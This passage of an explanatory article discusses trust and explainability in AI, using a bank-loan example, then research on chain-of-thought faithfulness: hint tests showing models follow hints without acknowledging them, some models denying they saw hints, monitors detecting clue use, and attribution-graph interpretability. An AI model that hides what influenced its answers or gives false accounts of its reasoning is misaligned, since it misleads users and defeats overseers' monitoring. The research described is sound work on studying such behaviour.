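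Kästner and colleagues give three reasons why an explanation might fail to raise trust. The person may already trust the system completely, the explanation may reveal a problem, or the person may be unable to understand or use the explanation. Only the last is a fault in the explanation, so tests of whether explanations work should include both good and bad systems and compare the results, as Hunsicker and colleagues did with good and bad scores.

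### Reliability without explanation

Some philosophers argue that people can have good reason to trust a system that nobody can explain. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Durán and Formanek defend this view for computer simulations. They think a simulation's results deserve trust when the simulation is a reliable process. They are responding to a problem raised by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, which is that no human can examine every step of a large computation as mathematicians can with a proof. Durán later extended the view to algorithms more generally, looking for reasons to trust them outside the algorithm instead of in its inner workings.

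People often trust each other on similar grounds. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues compare a doctor who cites respected studies with one who has a long history of correct diagnoses. They call trust in the first doctor intrinsic, because it depends on the doctor's reasoning, and trust in the second extrinsic, because it depends on observed behaviour. The philosopher Alex John London made a related case for medical AI in 2019, noting that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

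*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models explaining as a search through a network of knowledge, and concludes that the search can fail even if both sides have complete knowledge, communicate perfectly and want the same thing. If so, better explanation methods will never remove the need for extrinsic trust.

The pneumonia project shows a weakness in this position. The neural networks were highly accurate on test data, but the patients in those data had received the usual care, including intensive care for asthma, so measuring accuracy on them could not have revealed the danger of sending people with asthma home. Durán and Formanek could reply that the networks were reliable at predicting deaths under normal care but had never been reliable at deciding whom to admit. That is correct, but somebody had to notice the difference, and the researchers noticed it because of a readable rule.

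Critics have raised other problems:

- Humphreys objects that a few errors can be statistically insignificant and still very serious. A face recognition program might almost always identify the right suspect, and yet one false identification could be reason enough to stop calling it reliable. Durán defends reliabilism against this objection.
- *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* stresses that people who act on a system's results can't simply assume that they are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences. They have to assess the system's trustworthiness, so reliability that nobody has checked isn't enough.
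- Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that philosophers' usual account of scientific knowledge, which relies on networks of trust between people, has trouble accommodating opaque AI.

The second objection is the most useful in practice, and it is compatible with the basic idea. The bank could check its forest by following up thousands of loans. If the forest predicted repayment well for every group of applicants, a loan officer would have good reason to rely on it without understanding any of its trees. *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) takes a middle position. It connects trust with how much people need to monitor a system while using it, and accounts for the value of explanations in those terms.

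A long record of accurate predictions might persuade Ines that the forest is usually right, but it wouldn't tell her what to change. Reliability can replace an explanation when someone is deciding whether to rely on a system, but not when they want to know why it produced a result.

### Why developers should aim for trustworthiness

Developers can want people to trust a system for two reasons, as Kästner and colleagues point out. They may want more customers, in which case it doesn't matter whether the system deserves trust, or they may want people to rely on systems that do deserve trust. Kästner and colleagues argue that developers should give priority to making systems trustworthy, even if people don't trust them as a result.

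Their practical reason is that developers have more control over a system than over people's attitudes to it, which also depend on advertising, past experience and what their friends think. Their moral reason is that a fair system, even one nobody trusted, would do less harm than an unfair one. For example, if a court adopts a racist system for assessing defendants, either people eventually stop trusting it or they trust it by mistake and defendants suffer. They also expect trust in a good system to last longer, because the system is less likely to let people down.

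The moral reason is the most convincing. The practical one is weaker than it looks, because part (b) of their own definition depends on what a particular person has reason to believe. In their example, a new cancer detection system may be trustworthy to the engineer who built it but not to an oncologist who doesn't understand how it works. They answer that developers can supply evidence with the system, and they see a role for explanation here. An accurate explanation can give the oncologist good reason to believe that the system works properly.

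They present this as a point about justification, not psychology, so the experiments on trust don't refute it. The charts in the hiring experiment gave participants good reason to doubt the incorrect scores, but the participants failed to use it. Still, a developer who knows that people will read a chart this way can't assume that adding one is enough.

On this account, explainability helps to make a system trustworthy. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) also treats trustworthiness as the goal, with explainability as one of its four dimensions. The necessity claim instead makes trustworthiness a condition of explainability. Someone who accepted both views would have to say that the bank can't make its forest explainable until it is trustworthy, and can't make it fully trustworthy until it is explainable. The bank could meet both demands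 at the same moment, so they don't contradict each other. But nobody could call the forest explainable while the bank was still finding out whether it deserved trust, which is when the bank most needs an explanation.

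## Explanations from and about large language models

One short sum explains the bank's scorecard, and it is both accurate and easy to follow. Explanations of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, tend to be only one or the other. The reasoning a model writes before its answer is easy to read, but it may omit whatever decided the answer. Researchers can also trace part of the calculation inside a model, which shows more of what the model does, but only specialists can read the result.

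### How a model produces written reasoning

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates each token from all the text so far, including the user's question and what the model has already written. In a *chain of thought*, the model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, often by rewarding them for correct final answers.

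A chain of thought can help a model answer a question because the written steps become input for later tokens, much as someone doing long division relies on the figures already on the page. It therefore isn't just a post-hoc explanation. But the question is also input, so something in it can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

Suppose the bank replaces its forest with a language model that reads each application and recommends a decision. Ines's file contains the note "The branch manager expects to refuse this one." The model writes three sensible paragraphs about her debt and income, then recommends refusal. Every sentence about Ines may be true, but the model might have recommended the loan if the note hadn't been there.

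*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that such omissions occur because sentences in a chain of thought usually serve a purpose, and mentioning an influence may not help the model reach an answer. Many researchers still take the text to show how the model works. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also treated it as a way to make models interpretable. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

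### The hint test

The standard test of whether written reasoning has fidelity takes four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different option, such as a professor's opinion.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gives the score as:

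fidelity rate = (switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) ÷ (all switched answers)

The bank could run this test by adding the manager's note to 200 applications for which the model recommends a loan. If the model then recommends refusal in 60 cases and mentions the note in 21 of them, the rate is 21 ÷ 60, or 35%. The other 39 applicants would get reasons that omit the note, even though it changed the decision.

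A low rate doesn't always mean more hidden influence. If a second model switched in only 10 cases and mentioned the note once, its rate would be 10%, but it would mislead only nine applicants. The bank should know both how often a model follows hints and how often it mentions them when it does.

### What recent models leave out

In 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the test on 30 models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Anthropic had written in its documentation for several earlier Claude models that the test no longer worked because they rarely used the hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports that all 30 models still followed some wrong hints.

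Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were the most likely to acknowledge a hint they had followed. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often but rarely mentioned them. However, developers of the newest closed models show only a summary of the reasoning, so the full text might have mentioned a hint that the summary left out. Either way, a user who sees only the summary gets a poor explanation.

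All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from the test. A model that answers wrongly the first time may get the question right on a second attempt without using the hint, and the test then counts the answer as unfaithful because it doesn't mention the hint. When the researchers dropped questions that a model could sometimes answer without a hint, the median gap fell to 19 points.

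The type of hint matters as well. Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions and found fidelity rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no strong relationship to the models' size. Combining all the models gives these rates for five kinds of hint:

| What the hint tells the model | Share of switched answers that acknowledge it |
|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
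| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the correct answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged social pressure less often than they acknowledged information they weren't supposed to have. This is a problem for Ines, since a manager's expectation is a kind of social pressure.

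How openly a model reasons about a hint also depends on how the hint reaches it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models signs of a person's preferences, such as their politics. Some signs were in the user's message, while others came through a tool, such as an email lookup. The researchers counted the reasoning as open only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models stated this less often when the sign came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material instead of reading a summary. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close it. A bank's model would probably get the manager's note by opening a file,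 so it may be less likely to disclose the note's influence than if the note were in the user's message.

Young traces this kind of test to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning didn't mention them. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* then tested newer models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints the model had followed only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

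These percentages depend partly on how they were measured. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, perhaps partly because the hints were more explicit. Redwood Research could reproduce the 39% only by using an older Claude model to judge the reasoning. A newer judge rated the same texts as far more faithful. Young also got different overall rates from the same 10,276 switched answers, 69.7% with one way of judging and 82.6% with another. Comparisons between models or hints under one judge are therefore better evidence than any single percentage.

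### Does leaving out the hint show low fidelity?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A model's calculation is spread over a huge number of units, so any readable account of it must leave things out. They applied two other tests to reasoning that had failed the hint test:

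- They replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to it.
- They altered the model so that it "unlearned" one step of the reasoning, then checked whether this changed its answer.

Some of the reasoning passed. For one small Llama model, at least half of the chains of thought that the second test could assess contained a step that mattered. The researchers also found that reasoning can carry part of a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. For example, the manager's note might lead the bank's model to write at length about Ines's debt, and those paragraphs might then make a refusal more likely, so they would be part of its cause rather than invented afterwards.

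Zaman and Srivastava also let models answer each question many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. For hints in data tags or visual markers, extra attempts hardly helped. Even the 90% offers little reassurance to Ines, who would get only one letter. A model that mentions a hint in only one attempt out of eight has about an 88% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16, since 1 − (7/8)¹⁶ ≈ 0.88.

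A missing hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false, as the objection says. But the hint test keeps only the cases in which the hint seems to have changed the answer, so the reasoning in those cases leaves out a main reason for the answer. US credit rules forbid lenders from leaving out a main reason, even when every reason they do state is true. Reasoning that omits the note doesn't answer Ines if she asks why the bank refused her, though it may be adequate if she asks whether the bank got her debt right.

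Some explanations also contain false denials, which are worse than omissions and can't be excused as incompleteness. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions earlier research in which models used hints in a question but denied seeing any.

### Tasks that require written reasoning

The hints in most of these tests are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines hints that are harder to use. METR gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with hints about the answers. Some hints took work to use, such as one that required the model to solve a brainteaser in an email and add 4 to the result.

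METR examined 21,272 responses in which the model couldn't have used the clue without written reasoning. Only three plausibly hid both the main steps and the fact that there was a clue. A second model, which saw the reasoning but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the cases in which a clue was used and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. It performed well even for simple clues.

METR deliberately used a relaxed standard of fidelity. A response could pass by showing its main steps even if it gave a false source for them. In one of METR's illustrations, a model shows the clue's arithmetic but says the numbers came from a dream. Such a response is good enough for an auditor looking for suspicious behaviour, but it would mislead a user who wants to know where the answer came from. METR also used a special prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have led them to mention clues more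 often than they normally would.

In *LLM CoTs remain monitorable*, Dhoot found a similar pattern in 11 newer models. The models often followed simple hints without saying so. They rarely followed hints that needed calculation, but when they did, they wrote out the working.

These results help when a task is difficult, such as planning a long piece of sabotage, but they help little in Ines's case. A model can take in a note saying that the manager expects a refusal without writing out any of its own reasoning. If models learn to do harder tasks without writing out their reasoning, there will be fewer cases in which their written reasoning must reveal what they are doing.

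### Tracing the calculation inside a model

Researchers can instead examine the calculation itself. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method they developed at Anthropic for drawing an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps that led from one prompt to one output. A model's own neurons are hard to interpret, because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore proceed in stages:

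1. They train a substitute for part of the network. Its units, called features, more often respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital".
2. For one prompt, they add corrections for the substitute's errors and hold some of the model's other operations fixed.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.
4. They remove the less important features and connections.
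5. They label the remaining features and group similar ones together.
6. They change some features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

In the third step, the contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* is:

contribution = (activity of *s*) × (weight of the connection from *s* to *t*)

The contributions to a feature add up to its total input, much as Ines's income, savings and debt add up to her score on the scorecard.

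One graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum, while another computed that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit. Experiments like this give evidence for a graph beyond its plausibility, because their results could have contradicted it.

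### How well the graphs match the model

On its own, the substitute matches the original only moderately well. The largest one for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was demanding because it excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it.

After the corrections in the second step, the substitute's outputs exactly match the original model's for the prompt under study. The corrections guarantee this match, so it doesn't show that the two models produce those outputs for the same reasons. The bank's savings surrogate had the same weakness, since it matched every past decision while using the wrong input. Ameisen and colleagues therefore change features and compare the effects. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off.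 Larger tests were less encouraging. The corrected substitute and the original responded similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

Another measure, completeness, is the share of the inputs to important parts of the graph that comes from identified features and not from corrections or deleted material. For one prompt, the researchers compared four versions of the same graph:

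| Features and other nodes in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

This resembles the choice between the bank's small and large trees. The graph with 27 nodes is far easier to study, but it leaves out much more of the calculation.

The original method also did not fully explain attention, the mechanism language models use to move information from one part of a text to another. The first graphs showed what information had moved but not why. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added an explanation of why it moves. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents another method, ACC++, which also explains attention but needs no substitute model. This removes one source of mismatch, though people still have to interpret what the method finds.

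### Who can read an attribution graph

A graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, even after researchers remove the less important parts. Ameisen and colleagues built an interactive display to make their graphs manageable. They labelled the features by hand because they found human labels more reliable than automatic ones. No automatic method could produce all the groupings they needed.

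More recent projects try to reduce this work. *ADAG* (2026) groups a model's neurons automatically and describes each group in plain language. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to do the grouping and labelling, but tests this on only one model and 15 existing graphs. Its method also ignores where features occur in the prompt and how they influence each other, information that human experts would use.

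Automatic labels make the graphs easier to read, but they add another way an explanation can lack fidelity. Suppose a language model labels a feature in the bank's system "high debt" when the feature responds to any large number in an application. An auditor reading the label would misunderstand what the feature does, even if the graph's connections were accurate.

Who can get these explanations also depends on who has access to the model. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs of popular open-weight models. A bank that rents a closed model can't use these tools on it, because the bank doesn't have the weights.

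### Scoring the two kinds of explanation

A chain of thought or a graph can help people find out whether a system deserves trust, but it cannot make the system trustworthy, because trustworthiness is a property of the whole system.

| Property | Written reasoning | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Unreliable for simple influences, better when the task requires written working | Partial, but researchers can test it by changing the model |
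| Transparency | Little, because the text is an output and most of the calculation stays hidden | Some, for one prompt at a time |
| Understanding | Easy to read, but readers may not notice what is missing | Mostly limited to specialists |
| Trustworthiness | Not supplied, though it can expose some bad behaviour | Not supplied, though it can expose some faults |

The table does not show an important difference between readers who see a model's reasoning and those who see only its final answer. In a rough keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. The same response might therefore give a good explanation to a developer who reads the reasoning and a bad one to a customer.

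The four readings of the necessity claim lead to different verdicts:

| Reading | With written reasoning | With an attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| All-properties | Not explainable to anyone | Not explainable to anyone |
| One-of-each | Explainable to ordinary readers only when the text reports what mattered | Explainable to specialists when the graph captures enough of the calculation |
| Some-degree | Doubtful, because the text reveals so little of the workings | Possibly explainable to specialists, if the model is at all trustworthy |
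| Purpose | Adequate for checking the stated steps, but not for finding hidden influences | Useful to a developer looking for a fault, but not to Ines |

For the one-of-each reading to be plausible, the same explanation has to be faithful enough for a person and understandable to them. Giving Ines both the written reasoning for understanding and the graph for fidelity wouldn't help her, because she can't rely on the written reasoning and can't understand the graph. The bank could do the same with its forest by sending her the false letter with a printout of all 500 trees.

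The bank could give Ines such an explanation without tracing anything inside the model. It could run her application 20 times with the manager's note and 20 times without it, since a language model may answer differently each time. If the model recommended refusal 18 times with the note and 3 times without it, the bank could tell her that the note made a refusal much more likely. She would understand this explanation, and it would be true of the model regardless of what the model wrote about her debt in its reasoning.
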